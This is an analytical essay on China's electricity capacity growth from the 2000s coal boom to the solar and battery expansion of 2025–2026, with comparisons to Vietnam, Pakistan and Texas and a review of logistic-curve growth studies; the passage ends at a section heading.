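| Year | Capacity at year-end (GW) | Net increase (GW) | Growth in capacity | Generation (TWh) | Growth in generation |
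|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 357 | – | – | 1,640 | 11% |
| 2003 | 393 | 36 | 10.1% | 1,911 | 16% |
| 2004 | 440 | 47 | 12.0% | 2,203 | 15% |
| 2005 | 517 | 77 | 17.5% | 2,500 | 13% |
| 2006 | 624 | 107 | 20.6% | 2,866 | 15% |
| 2007 | 718 | 94 | 15.2% | 3,282 | 15% |
| 2008 | 793 | 75 | 10.4% | 3,496 | 7% |
| 2009 | 874 | 81 | 10.3% | 3,715 | 6% |
| 2010 | 966 | 92 | 10.6% | 4,207 | 13% |
| 2011 | 1,063 | 96 | 9.9% | 4,713 | 12% |
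| 2012 | 1,145 | 82 | 7.8% | 4,988 | 6% |
| 2013 | 1,258 | 113 | 9.9% | 5,432 | 9% |
| 2014 | 1,370 | 113 | 8.9% | 5,794 | 4% |
| 2015 | 1,525 | 146 | 10.6% | 5,815 | 0% |

The Chinese authorities often revised these numbers. The council raised the 2014 capacity total to 1,379 GW, and the increase for 2015 starts from that higher figure. The statistics office later raised its 2014 generation figure. Comparing that figure with the one for 2013 would overstate growth, so the table gives the growth in consumption for 2014 instead. Older sources give initial counts, such as the 713 GW China Daily (2008) reported for 2007.

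The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *China's Power Sector Reforms* (2006), marveled that China had added 117 GW in 2004 and 2005, about the total capacity of France. Revised figures raise the two-year addition to 124 GW. Growth sped up in 2006, when companies put 101 GW of new units into service, according to Electricity Forum's *By the Year of 2020, the Amount of Installed Generation Capacity*. They added another 102 GW in 2007, of which 84 GW was thermal, a category that is more than 90 percent coal. The net increase for 2006 is larger than 101 GW, probably because the council also counted older plants it had previously missed.

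China's generating capacity and output both grew by about 15 percent a year from 2002 to 2007, doubling in five years. American utilities took about nine years to double their output after 1950. In absolute terms, China's output grew most in 2010 and 2011, by about 500 TWh a year, or 57 average gigawatts. That was more than four times the yearly increase in the United States in the early 1970s.

Hardly anyone had expected such fast growth. *Reform of the Chinese Electric Power Market*, written soon after 2002, cites a projection of about 25 GW a year for the next two decades. According to Power Magazine's *China* (2010), forecasters in 2006 still expected 560 GW in 2010, but China passed that level before the end of 2006. Extending the previous two decades' growth of 8 percent a year would have given about 660 GW for 2010, less than 70 percent of the actual figure. American and French planners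 had made the opposite mistake of predicting too much growth, and both errors came from assuming that the recent past would continue.

### Local money, a building ban and a shortage

Until 1985 the central government owned every power plant and paid for every new one, but could not afford enough of them. Factories in many areas had power only two or three days a week, according to Power Magazine's *China Wrestles with Power Shortages*. In 1985 the government invited local governments and companies to invest, and let them control the plants they paid for and keep the profits. Local sources supplied 14 percent of power-sector investment in 1987 and an average of 40 percent from 1991 to 1995.

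A pricing rule called "new price for new power" attracted investors. The government set a separate price for each new plant, high enough to repay its loans and provide a fixed profit. In 2001, plants from before 1985 received an average of 0.24 yuan per kilowatt-hour, while plants whose prices the government had approved in 1997 received 0.41 yuan. Like American rate-of-return regulation, the rule made new plants a safe investment and gave investors little reason to control costs.

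The long shortage was over by 1996. The Asian financial crisis then reduced demand, and the government, expecting the surplus to last, stopped approving new plants. The IEA dates this ban from 1999 to 2002, while Power Magazine dates it from 1997 to 1999. Either way, few plants were close to completion when demand recovered.

Demand recovered very fast after the central government stimulated the economy in 2002 and heavy industry boomed. Industry and construction used nearly three-quarters of China's electricity, so a boom in steel and cement raised demand far more than a boom in services would have. The power shortfall was about 10 GW in 2003 and as much as 30 GW in 2004, and by 2005 it affected 25 of the 31 provinces and major cities. In Zhejiang, on the east coast, outages averaged 11 days a month in the first half of 2004. More than 6,000 businesses in Beijing had to close for a week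 each summer. Factories bought diesel generators, which helped double China's net oil imports in two years.

Coal deliveries were part of the problem, since a province could have enough plants and still lack power if too little coal reached them. *The Coal Industry in China and secondarily India* reports that coal took up 45 percent of the country's railway capacity, and in the winter of 2003–04 some power stations ran short of fuel.

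### The 2002 split and the race to build

In December 2002, as the shortage began, the government broke up the State Power Corporation, which owned 46 percent of the country's generating capacity and 90 percent of its transmission network. Two new companies took over the grid, four took over engineering and construction services, and five generating groups (Huaneng, Datang, Huadian, Guodian and China Power Investment) received about 20 GW of plants each. All eleven companies remained state-owned. The reformers wanted the five generating groups to compete on price in regional markets, but those markets never developed beyond limited trials, and the groups competed by building more power plants.

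Their revenue depended on two rules. From 2004 the government set one price in each province for all new coal plants of the same type, based on the average cost of building and running one. Grid companies also had to give similar plants about the same number of operating hours a year, however efficient they were. Ren, Branstetter and colleagues (2019), in *Why Has China Overinvested in Coal Power?*, argue that the two rules together made coal power almost free of risk. A company's sales were:

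company's output = provincial demand for coal power × (company's capacity ÷ all coal capacity in the province)

Suppose a province needs 50 TWh of coal power a year and has 10 GW of coal plants, so each plant runs 5,000 hours a year. A group that owns 2 GW sells 10 TWh. If it builds another 1 GW, it owns 3 of 11 GW and sells 13.6 TWh, although demand has not changed. The other companies' sales fall from 40 to 36.4 TWh. At a margin over fuel costs of 0.15 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the group earns about 550 million yuan more a year from a plant that cost about 4 billion yuan. Its rivals have the same incentive to build, and if they all do, all the plants run fewer hours.

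In the same example, a company that owned all 10 GW would gain nothing from the extra plant, and one with State Power's 46 percent share would gain 2.5 TWh instead of 3.6. The 2002 split therefore probably strengthened the incentive to build, even though prices stayed under government control. This stronger incentive did no harm during the shortage, because the country needed all the power it could get. Once demand slowed, each company still had good reason to build a plant the province did not need.

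Power companies could raise money easily. State development banks gradually took over the central government's share of the funding. Domestic commercial banks began to invest in the early 1990s and supplied about 20 percent of all funds by 2002. The state owned these banks too, and state-owned companies earned over 90 percent of the power sector's revenue, so lenders and borrowers both expected the government to keep them from failing. Investment in power plants and the grid rose from about 280 billion yuan in 2003 to 568 billion in 2007.

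Three Chinese manufacturers, in Harbin, Shanghai and Sichuan, produced most of the boilers and turbines. They made standard units of 300 and 600 MW, at first with fairly ordinary steam conditions and later with more efficient designs under foreign licenses. A study by Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, found that the more efficient plants cost about a fifth as much to build in China as in Japan, though the Japanese plants had better pollution controls. *Coal-Fired Generation Overcapacity in China* (Kahrl, 2016) assumes a cost of about 4,000 yuan per kilowatt, or about $600 at the exchange rate of the time. American developers had paid about the same per kilowatt, in nominal dollars, for gas plants around 2000.

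Construction was also quick. Government rules required builders to finish a 300 MW unit within 24 months and a 600 MW unit within 26. By comparison, EDF's fastest series of reactors had taken more than five years. Short construction times let companies respond to the 2003 shortage while it lasted, but also let them all respond at once.

China expanded its transmission network along with its power plants, which American developers had not done during the gas boom. The grid's share of power-sector investment rose from about a fifth before 1995 to 44 percent over the next five years. In 2007, grid companies built about 41,000 kilometers of lines at 220 kilovolts or more, according to China Energy Portal's *2007 & 2006 detailed electricity statistics*. By mid-2009 China had the world's largest transmission network. But the IEA found in 2006 that links between regions were still weak during the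 shortage, so one province could have a surplus while its neighbor rationed power.

### Provinces that did not wait for permission

Provincial leaders wanted plants because their promotion depended largely on economic growth. A power station raised growth during construction and again when it supplied new factories. It also brought in taxes and revenue from land. Leaders could press local companies to invest because the province owned them, and the five national groups because the groups needed land and local permits.

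In December 2004, 280 GW of plants were under construction, according to Xinhua's *Boom of new power plants a concern* (2004). Xinhua's *Power plant investment face curbs* (2004) reports that Xu Dingming, head of the central planning agency's energy bureau, said local governments had let companies start 120 GW of plants without authorization. If both figures are right, more than 40 percent of the capacity under construction lacked approval.

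Power Magazine gives a different account, in which Beijing responded to the shortage by letting local governments decide. The legal record supports Xu's account. Before 2004, local agencies could review small projects, and they supported a great many small coal plants. They also supported larger plants that Beijing never approved, which Kahrl and Wang call "technically illegal". In 2004 the government formally gave the central planning agency sole authority to approve coal plants that supplied the grid. But central approval was slow, and provinces with blackouts went ahead without waiting for it.

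Inner Mongolia, a coal-rich northern region, went furthest in building unauthorized plants. In July 2005 a turbine building collapsed at a plant that crews were rushing to finish before regulators noticed, and six workers died. Investigators found that the region had illegally built about ten plants totaling 8.6 GW, according to Probe International's *China Energy Industry* (2006). The State Council, China's cabinet, reprimanded the region's leaders. Most unauthorized plants were harder to punish because they employed people and supplied power the country needed. In June 2006 Zhang Guobao, the deputy head of the planning agency, admitted that dealing with them was "very difficult", according to Mail & Guardian's *China warns too many power plants are being built* (2006).

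The central government created the prices, companies and banks that made building plants attractive, but the common explanation that China built quickly because Beijing ordered it is largely wrong for these years. The government had no national five-year plan for electricity after the early 2000s, its officials warned of a surplus as early as 2004, and it raised interest rates and restricted lending to slow construction.

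### Idle plants, unprofitable plants and dirty air

The surplus that officials had predicted for 2006 became serious with the financial crisis of 2008, when factories closed and growth in electricity consumption fell to about 5 percent. Companies still opened 90.5 GW of plants that year (China Daily, 2009) because they had started building them during the boom. A government stimulus program then revived heavy industry, and demand absorbed much of the surplus by 2011.

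The second surplus lasted longer. From 2010 to 2015 capacity rose 55 percent and consumption 38 percent. The average capacity factor of thermal plants fell from 67 percent in 2005 to 54 percent in 2014. The first figure is no fair standard, because plants ran unusually hard during the shortage, so Kahrl compared capacity with peak load instead. He counted only the capacity that would be available at the peak, which gave 1,040 to 1,069 GW, depending on how many of the factories' own plants he included. Peak load in 2014 was 834 GW:

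reserve margin = (1,040 − 834) ÷ 834 = 25% (or 28% with the higher figure)

With the 15 percent margin that American planners often use, China needed 959 GW, so it had 81 to 110 GW too much. The calculation treats the country as a single system. Provinces could not share power that freely, so some of the apparent surplus could not reach the provinces that needed it.

Power companies also paid market prices for coal but sold electricity at a price the government set. Coal doubled in price between 2001 and 2004. In December 2004 the planning agency adopted a formula that was supposed to pass on about 70 percent of any large change in coal prices, but the formula did not specify how customers would pay. Officials who feared inflation were reluctant to raise electricity prices. Suppose a plant burns half a kilogram of coal per kilowatt-hour and receives 0.40 yuan. With coal at 500 yuan a ton,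 fuel costs 0.25 yuan and the plant covers its other costs. At 850 yuan a ton, fuel costs 0.425 yuan and the plant loses money on every kilowatt-hour.

Many companies responded by running their plants less. In 2011 at least 12 provinces were each short of 2 GW or more, and Zhejiang was short of 8.8 GW, or 19 percent of its demand. Power Magazine reports that the Chinese call this a "soft shortage", as opposed to the "hard shortages" of earlier years, when China had too few plants. Nationally, China had enough capacity in 2011, but the price of electricity was too low for owners to want to use it, so capacity figures would not have predicted the shortage.

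The power sector was also China's largest polluter. In the mid-2000s it produced about half of the country's sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and 80 percent of its nitrogen oxides. Few older plants had equipment to clean their smoke. The IEA cites estimates that air pollution from all sources cost between 3 and 8 percent of national income. Plans for new coal plants led to large street protests in Guangdong, Hunan and Inner Mongolia, according to *Green economy or coal 'counter-revolution'?* (2016), by the Polish research institute OSW. In 2013 the government banned new coal plants in the three most crowded regions, around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

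### What happened when provinces took over approvals

In November 2014 the central government gave provinces the authority to approve coal plants, to reduce paperwork for business. The change let Ren and colleagues estimate how much coal plant construction the slow approval process had been holding back.

The study uses records of 313 coal projects approved between June 2013 and March 2016 to compare the 17 months before the change with the 17 months after it.

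| | 17 months before | 17 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Projects approved | 56 | 253 |
| Capacity approved | 57 GW | 240 GW |
| Average size | 1.0 GW | 0.9 GW |

Approved capacity rose more than fourfold. The average wait between a project's preliminary environmental approval and its final approval fell by more than half, from about two years, roughly as long as construction took.

Coal was also getting cheaper in these years while the price of electricity lagged behind, so companies would have wanted more plants in any case. To separate the effects, Ren and colleagues used a regression on monthly data for 30 provinces:

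approved capacity = province's usual level + seasonal effect + effect of the 2014 change + effect of profit margins + effect of operating hours

In one version of the estimate, the change raised approvals in the average province by about 360 MW a month, from an earlier level of about 120 MW a month. A second version suits the data better, because most provinces approved nothing in most months. It puts approvals after the change at about three times the earlier rate, with a margin of error from just under two times to about five.

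The comparison has a serious weakness because every province received the new authority at once, leaving none under the old system to show what would have happened without the change. The change was also less sudden than the design assumes. Greenpeace's *Study on Economics of Coal-fired Power Generation Projects in China* describes three national agencies giving up their powers one after another between January 2014 and March 2015.

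A backlog may also explain some of the surge, though probably not most of it. If companies apply at a steady rate and the wait for approval falls from two years to one, an extra year's worth of approvals arrives during the changeover. Over 17 months, that would raise approvals by about 70 percent, well short of the tripling.

Differences between provinces are better evidence. Ren and colleagues expected the change to matter most where coal mining was important, since a new plant there also creates demand for local coal. After the change, each additional million tons of monthly coal production was associated with 15 MW more approved capacity a month, an association that was not clear before. The average province mined about 10 million tons a month, which implies an extra 150 MW a month, or 54 GW a year across 30 provinces. That is about a quarter of what provinces approved in 2015. Falling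 coal prices complicate this result too, because they gave the leaders of mining provinces a new reason to look for coal customers.

Faster approval clearly increased approvals, by a factor of perhaps two to four, but it did much less to increase the supply of electricity. China's electricity output hardly grew in 2015, and the first official figures, reported by Enerdata, showed its first fall since 1968. The permits issued that year mostly added to a surplus of capacity. During the shortage ten years earlier, provinces had built plants without permits, so slow approval had probably caused little delay. From March 2016 the central government restricted new coal plants again, and in 2016 and 2017 it cancelled or suspended up to 90 GW. Coal plants later returned to favor, and provinces approved another 114 GW in 2023, according to *China risks missing multiple climate commitments as coal power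 approvals continue* (2024) by CREA and GEM, two research groups that track coal projects.

### Policy or industrialization?

In 2003 China used 1,470 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person, half the world average and an eighth of the American level. Its economy was growing by about 10 percent a year, with much of the growth in heavy industry. For two decades electricity use had grown slightly more slowly than GDP, but after 2001 it grew faster than GDP. A country at this stage can hardly avoid fast growth in demand. By 2008 China used about as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1950, and its electricity output then grew 7.5 percent a year until 2015, close to the American rate of the 1950s.

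But low consumption and unmet demand were not enough to produce the doubling in five years. China had been even poorer in the 1980s and early 1990s, and for most of that time it also had factories waiting for power, yet its generation grew by only 7.8 percent a year from 1980 to 2000. By 2003 China had several things it had lacked in 1985: manufacturers that could equip 80 or 90 GW of coal plants a year, banks with the money to finance them, prices that covered the cost, and many companies that were free to build. Policy had created most of these, although twenty years of industrial growth had made them affordable.

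The two causes also overlap. Cheap state credit paid for steel mills as well as the power plants that supplied them, and heavy industry bought electricity at favorable rates, so policy created some of the demand. The 15 percent therefore can't be divided cleanly between them. As a rough guide, a developing industrial economy can expect the 7 or 8 percent a year that China managed both before and after the boom, even under quite different policies. The rest came from an unusual burst of heavy industry and from institutions that let supply catch up with demand in about three years.

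The two causes are easier to separate after 2012, because demand weakened while the institutions stayed the same. Companies added a record 146 GW in 2015, when demand was almost flat. Almost half of that was coal, and most of the rest was wind and solar, which had their own government targets. The system had ended the shortage quickly, but it had no comparable way to stop building afterward, except for orders from Beijing.

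## Solar panels and batteries since 2015: expansion by factory production

China's solar capacity grew from 43 GW at the end of 2015 to 1,202 GW at the end of 2025, or 39 percent a year. Its total capacity grew about 15 percent a year during the coal boom. Solar panels and batteries leave the factory nearly complete, so builders can add them faster than reactors or coal plants. But panels have a low capacity factor and produce nothing at night.

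### Factories and building sites

A reactor supplies no electricity until it is almost complete, but a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, and its owner can connect one block while crews are still installing the next. In *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021), the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg calls such a place an "assembly site" rather than a construction site. A large solar farm usually takes about a year to install, and a battery site often takes less.

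Short construction times reduce the amount of unfinished work that somebody has to finance and staff:

capacity under construction = capacity finished per year × years to build

EDF connected 5 GW of reactors a year in the early 1980s, and each took about 6.3 years to build, so it had roughly 32 GW under construction at any time. A company that installs 5 GW of solar a year has only about 5 GW under construction. But at a capacity factor of 13 percent, about the Chinese average, it takes 28 GW of panels to match the output of 5 GW of French reactors, so a solar company adding as much energy each year would have almost as many gigawatts under construction as EDF did. Each gigawatt would still cost much less and start earning money within a year.

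Repetition also lowers costs. Engineers describe this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles:

cost after n doublings = original cost × (1 − learning rate)^n

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) gives a learning rate of 20 percent for solar panels, meaning that costs fall by 20 percent each time production doubles. It also reports that costs fell 90 percent in a decade while production doubled about every three years. These figures are inconsistent, because a decade contains about 3.3 such doublings, which would cut costs by only 52 percent. A 90 percent cut would take about ten doublings. Either production grew faster than reported, or much of the drop had other causes, such as cheaper materials and competition among Chinese manufacturers.

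The same study compares the planned and final costs of 11,011 projects. On average, solar farms went over budget by 1 percent, wind farms by 12 percent, fossil-fuel plants by 18 percent and nuclear plants by 120 percent. More than half of the nuclear projects, but only one of the 41 solar projects, went over budget by more than 50 percent. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors attribute the smaller overruns to modular construction. However, they classified the four project types with the smallest overruns as modular, so their statistical test is partly circular. They also measured from the final investment decision, which leaves out any years a project spent waiting for permits or a grid connection.

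*Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) measures speed more directly, as the time a technology takes to grow from 1 to 50 percent of its market. It finds that technologies with small, cheap units generally spread faster. In a summary, IIASA (2020), an Austrian research institute, cautions that solar panels still need electricity networks.

Factory output did not limit how fast solar power grew in 2025, though in principle it can. Chinese factories made 833 GW of solar cells that year, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), while the country installed 315 GW. pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) specifies that the installation figure is for alternating current, so the panels' own rating was somewhat higher. Even so, the factories could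 have supplied about twice as many panels as China installed. Many of the rest went abroad, which lets a country without a solar industry expand just as quickly.

### China's additions, 2020 to 2026

China's National Energy Administration publishes the additions by source. Wang (2025) compiles the 2024 figures and the percentage changes from 2023 in *Monthly China Energy Update*. The 2026 row is the net increase in capacity from January to October, based on official totals in 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026).

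| Year | Solar (GW) | Wind (GW) | Thermal (GW) | Hydro and nuclear (GW) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 48 | 72 | 56 | 14 | 191 |
| 2021 | 55 | 48 | 46 | 27 | 176 |
| 2022 | 87 | 38 | 45 | 26 | 200 |
| 2023 | 217 | 76 | 58 | 9 | 360 |
| 2024 | 277 | 79 | 54 | 18 | 429 |
| 2025 | 315 | 119 | 93 | 15 | 543 |
| 2026, to October | 128 | 70 | 71, with hydro and nuclear | – | 269 |

The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026) reports that China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025. This is consistent with the capacity statistics, which show a net increase of about 540 GW, from about 3,350 GW at the end of 2024 to 3,891 GW a year later. The China Electricity Council puts the additions at 550 GW.

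Writers who warn of an American "electron gap" with China often cite the 429 GW for 2024. Converting such a figure to energy requires a separate capacity factor for each source. The factors below are each source's 2025 output in China divided by what its average capacity that year would have produced at full power. The last column gives the actual change in each source's output, according to the statistics office.

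| Source | Added in 2025 (GW) | Capacity factor | Output in a full year (TWh) | Average gigawatts | Actual change in output, 2025 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 13% | 359 | 41 | +334 |
| Wind | 119 | 22% | 230 | 26 | +131 |
| Thermal | 93 | 48% | 391 | 45 | −45 |
| Hydro and nuclear | 15 | 44% | 58 | 7 | +70 |
| Total | 543 | 22% | 1,038 | 118 | +488 |

The 543 GW therefore shrinks to about 118 average gigawatts. The same method turns the 429 GW of 2024 into 88.

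Actual generation grew by even less in 2025, by 488 TWh or 56 average gigawatts, according to the China Electricity Council's annual report, reproduced in Zhitong Finance's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026* (2026). The main reason is that generation can't grow faster than demand. Customers needed about 5 percent more electricity, wind and solar supplied almost all of the increase, and coal plants ran less. Many of the new plants also ran for only part of the year, and grid operators turned away some wind and solar power. In 2024 demand grew by 623 TWh, or 71 average gigawatts, according to GreenTech Lead's *Clean energy meets 81% of China’s power demand growth in 2024*.

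In 2011 China added 96 GW of capacity, mostly coal, and its electricity output grew by about 500 TWh. In 2025 it added more than five times as much capacity, and output grew by about the same amount.

Relative to the size of its power system, France added nuclear output more than twice as fast as China added wind and solar output in 2025. China's wind and solar output rose by 465 TWh that year, equal to 4.5 percent of its total generation. French nuclear output grew by the equivalent of 11 percent of total generation a year from 1980 to 1985. In absolute terms, China's increase was 14 times France's annual increase.

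### Lines, storage and more coal

Much of China's best land for wind and solar farms is in the north and west, far from the large eastern cities. By the end of 2025 the country had 46 ultra-high-voltage lines and could send 370 GW between provinces, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). A fifth of all electricity crossed a provincial border. 丁, 孙 and 杨 (2026), in *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*, report that grid companies spent 640 billion yuan in 2025 and added 47,529 kilometers of lines at 220 kilovolts or more. Line construction has grown much less than generating capacity additions since 2007, when grid companies built about 41,000 kilometers and the country added a sixth as much capacity as in 2025.

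China also installed 62 GW of batteries and other new storage in 2025. These can hold 183 GWh, enough to run at full power for about three hours. They brought the country's total for such storage to about 350 GWh, which could supply its average load for 18 minutes. Storage on that scale helps with the evening peak, but it can't replace power plants during a windless, cloudy week.

Coal plants still do that job. In 2021 high coal prices led to blackouts and factory closures in about 20 provinces, and provincial governments responded by approving many new plants, according to Changemakr's *China’s coal power rebounds as record clean energy goes to waste* (2026). As in 2011, the country had enough plants, but many owners lost money by running them. The new plants began opening in large numbers a few years later. China brought 78 GW of coal capacity into service in 2025, according to AP's *Why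 China is building so many coal plants* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it added another 30 GW and retired only 2.7 GW, according to CREA and GEM's *China Coal power review H1 2026* (2026).

New coal plants in China provide firm capacity, and since 2024 the government has paid them a fixed amount per kilowatt for being available. They also compete with wind and solar farms for customers. Coal-fired generation rose 3.4 percent in the first half of 2026. In the same months, China wasted enough wind and solar power to cover all the growth in electricity demand, according to CREA's *Built for backup, contracted to run*.

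The China Electricity Council also distinguished between total and firm capacity in its forecast for 2026. It expected more than 400 GW of additions but only about 100 GW of "effective" capacity, meaning capacity available at peak demand, according to *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (廖, 2026). That 100 GW is roughly equal to the expected growth in peak load.

### Guaranteed prices and the rush of 2025

For most of this period, solar companies knew what price they would receive. From 2011 the government set a national price for solar power that was well above the price of coal power. When it cut this support in 2018, yearly additions fell from 53 GW in 2017 to 44 GW in 2018 and 30 GW in 2019. By 2021 panels were cheap enough for the government to stop subsidizing most new solar farms. Grid companies still bought much of these farms' output at a fixed price tied to that of coal power, so a farm could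 earn as much for power sold at noon, when the grid had too much, as for power sold in the late afternoon.

In February 2025 the government announced that plants completed from June 1 would have to sell their electricity at market prices. Provinces could still hold auctions to guarantee a price for part of the output, but developers did not know how high that price would be. They hurried to finish under the old rules and connected 93 GW of solar in May, compared with 14 GW in June.

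The effect lasted into 2026. China added 72.1 GW of solar in the first half of the year, 66 percent less than a year earlier, according to SustainabilityOnline's *China adds less solar, wind energy capacity in 2026*. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because the first half of 2025 included the rush. Compared with the first half of 2024, the drop was about 30 percent. From July to October 2026, solar capacity rose by roughly 56 GW, compared with about 41 GW in the same months of 2025. Developers evidently finished many projects a few months early to meet the deadline. It is too early to tell how much the loss of a guaranteed price has lowered the long-run pace of installation.

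### Vietnam, Pakistan and Texas

Vietnam had about 0.1 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2018 and 16.5 GW at the end of 2020. The government had offered solar farms 9.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years if they began operating by June 30, 2019. A second offer, with lower prices, ran until the end of 2020 and paid the most for rooftop panels. By then, people and companies had connected more than 100,000 rooftop systems. In two years, Vietnam added solar capacity equal to about a third of its total generating capacity in 2018. These panels supplied about a tenth of its electricity in 2021, or an average of roughly 3 GW.

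Developers had built so many solar farms in two sunny southern provinces, Ninh Thuan and Binh Thuan, that the power lines were full and operators had to limit the output of many farms. The government made no third offer, and construction nearly stopped. In 2023 northern Vietnam had blackouts while the south had surplus power, because too few lines connected them. The state utility then built a 519-kilometer high-voltage line to the north in about seven months, so even transmission can be built quickly when a government removes the obstacles.

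Pakistan's expansion had no comparable program behind it. The country imported about 17 GW of solar panels in 2024, when the power plants on its grid had a total capacity of about 46 GW. The price of grid electricity had more than doubled within a few years, partly because customers were paying for power plants that the country hardly used. Households, farmers and factories bought cheap Chinese panels instead. At a capacity factor of 16 percent, 17 GW of panels would produce about 24 TWh a year, or an average of 2.7 GW. That is almost a fifth of what Pakistan's grid supplies, although dealers don't install every panel in the year they import it.

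Panels on a customer's own roof or land need no new transmission line and little official permission. But their owners still want grid power after sunset, and they buy less of it during the day, so the utility has fewer sales to cover its fixed costs. If it raises prices to make up the difference, it encourages more people to buy panels. Cheap panels therefore make this "death spiral" more plausible than it was in 1984, when Kaufman and colleagues doubted it.

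In Texas, which relies on merchant generators, the capacity of large solar farms grew from about 2 GW at the end of 2019 to about 30 GW at the end of 2024, and that of batteries grew from almost nothing to about 10 GW. Solar farms produced 45 TWh in the first nine months of 2025, equal to 12 percent of demand on the state's main grid. Federal tax credits and plenty of open land helped. So did the grid operator, which connects new plants faster than most others in the United States, partly because it leaves plant owners with the risk that congested lines will limit their sales.

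The developers also benefited from earlier planning. Between 2008 and 2014 state regulators had companies build about $7 billion of transmission lines to windy West Texas and charged the cost to all customers. Solar farms later used the same lines, but in 2022 the grid operator still had to turn away 9 percent of the available solar power, mostly because of congestion. Most Texas batteries hold only one to two hours of output, enough to move some afternoon power into the evening but not to cover the night.

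All three places added panels quickly, though one had a state price guarantee, one had no program, and one had a competitive market. Fast solar expansion therefore seems to require little more than affordable panels and an electricity price that makes them worthwhile. To deliver the power at other times and places, Vietnam and Texas also needed transmission lines that no solar developer was likely to build alone.

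### One gigawatt around the clock

This record is good evidence that a country can add daytime energy within a year or two. It is weaker evidence that solar panels and batteries can supply a customer that needs power all day, since China and Texas still rely largely on coal or gas plants at night and in winter.

Suppose a customer uses one continuous gigawatt, or 24 GWh a day, and wants to supply it with panels and batteries alone. On an average day, the panels supply it directly for nine hours. Batteries must deliver the other 15 GWh, and they lose about 15 percent of the energy that goes through them. The panels therefore have to produce:

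9 GWh + 15 GWh ÷ 0.85 = 26.6 GWh a day

At the average American solar capacity factor of 24 percent, that takes:

26.6 GWh ÷ (24 hours × 0.24) = 4.6 GW of panels

The customer also needs 15 GWh of batteries. The panels would cover roughly 110 square kilometers.

This system cannot meet the customer's demand in winter. At the December capacity factor of 13.1 percent, the panels produce 14.6 GWh a day, 55 percent of what the customer needs. Covering an average December day would take 8.5 GW of panels, which in June would produce 2.4 times as much as the customer could use. Even with 8.5 GW, three overcast days with output at 30 percent of the December average would leave a gap of about 48 GWh, more than three times what the batteries hold. Keeping the 4.6 GW of panels and adding a 1 GW gas plant or grid connection would usually be cheaper. The panels would still save most of the fuel the gas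 plant would otherwise burn, but the customer would again depend on turbines, pipelines or transmission lines.

At China's capacity factor of 13 percent, a customer that uses one gigawatt continuously needs 8.5 GW of solar panels just to match its demand on average over a year. The 315 GW that China installed in 2025 could supply 37 such customers if each also had 15 GWh of batteries. The storage that China added that year was enough for 12 customers.

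## Studies since 2009 that turn past growth into limits

Climate researchers asked how fast energy systems can grow long before AI forecasters did. Their scenarios are computer-modeled paths to a given limit on global warming, and they usually require wind, solar or nuclear power to expand many times over within a few decades. Since 2009 researchers have compared that pace with the historical record. One study found that growth in the scenarios was slower than past growth and another found that it was faster, partly because the two measured growth differently.

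In 2009 Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of the oil company Shell proposed "laws" of energy growth in *Nature*. Under these laws, as summarized in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2012), a new energy source grows about 26 percent a year for two decades, until it supplies about 1 percent of the world's energy. Growth is then roughly linear until the source reaches its final share.

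Twenty years at 26 percent multiplies output by 100, so the first law allows very fast growth. The second law is much more restrictive. If a source with a 1 percent share kept growing 26 percent a year, it would reach 10 percent in ten years (ignoring growth in total energy use). If it only kept adding the same amount each year, about a quarter of a percentage point, reaching 10 percent would take 35 years.

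### The logistic curve and its maximum growth rate

Most later studies describe growth with a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

y(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

Here y is the technology's share of electricity in year t, L is the ceiling it eventually approaches, and k sets how steep the curve is. The year t₀ is the inflection point, when the share has reached half of L and is growing fastest. The speed at any moment is:

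growth = k × y × (1 − y ÷ L)

At the inflection point, where y = L ÷ 2, this gives the maximum growth rate:

G = k × L ÷ 4

For a technology with a ceiling of 20 percent and a k of 0.3, G is 1.5 percentage points a year. Going from a tenth to nine-tenths of the ceiling takes ln 81 ÷ k, or about 15 years.

While y is small, y ÷ L is close to zero, so growth is almost exponential whatever the ceiling. The table shows three hypothetical technologies that all start at 0.2 percent of electricity with a k of 0.3.

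| Year | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 40% | Exponential, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 15 | 6.5% | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| 20 | 8.9% | 26.8% | 80.7% |
| Maximum growth per year | 0.75 points | 3 points | none |

One of these technologies has four times the maximum growth rate of another, but after five years nobody could tell them apart, because real figures also vary with the weather and with subsidies. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues show the same problem in real data in *Supplementary Information for Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*. They fitted curves to the growth of wind, solar, gas turbines and mobile phones, cutting the data off at different earlier years. The estimated ceiling changed substantially as they added years.

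For this reason, many researchers report G instead of L. Once a country has passed its inflection point, G can be measured from the data and depends little on where the curve will end. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a project that uses G because it is stable over time.

However, it is not always clear whether a country has passed the inflection point. In *Limits to growth*, Hansen (2017) found that a logistic curve fitted hydropower, nuclear power and European solar capacity well. Hydropower had leveled off because the best dam sites were taken. European solar installation had slowed mainly because governments cut subsidies after 2011, but by 2023 it was almost three times the 2011 peak. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) recommends treating S-curves as common patterns, not as laws or causes. The solar case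 supports that advice, because the curve fitted both slowdowns equally well but only the one in hydropower lasted.

### Scenarios that looked slower than history

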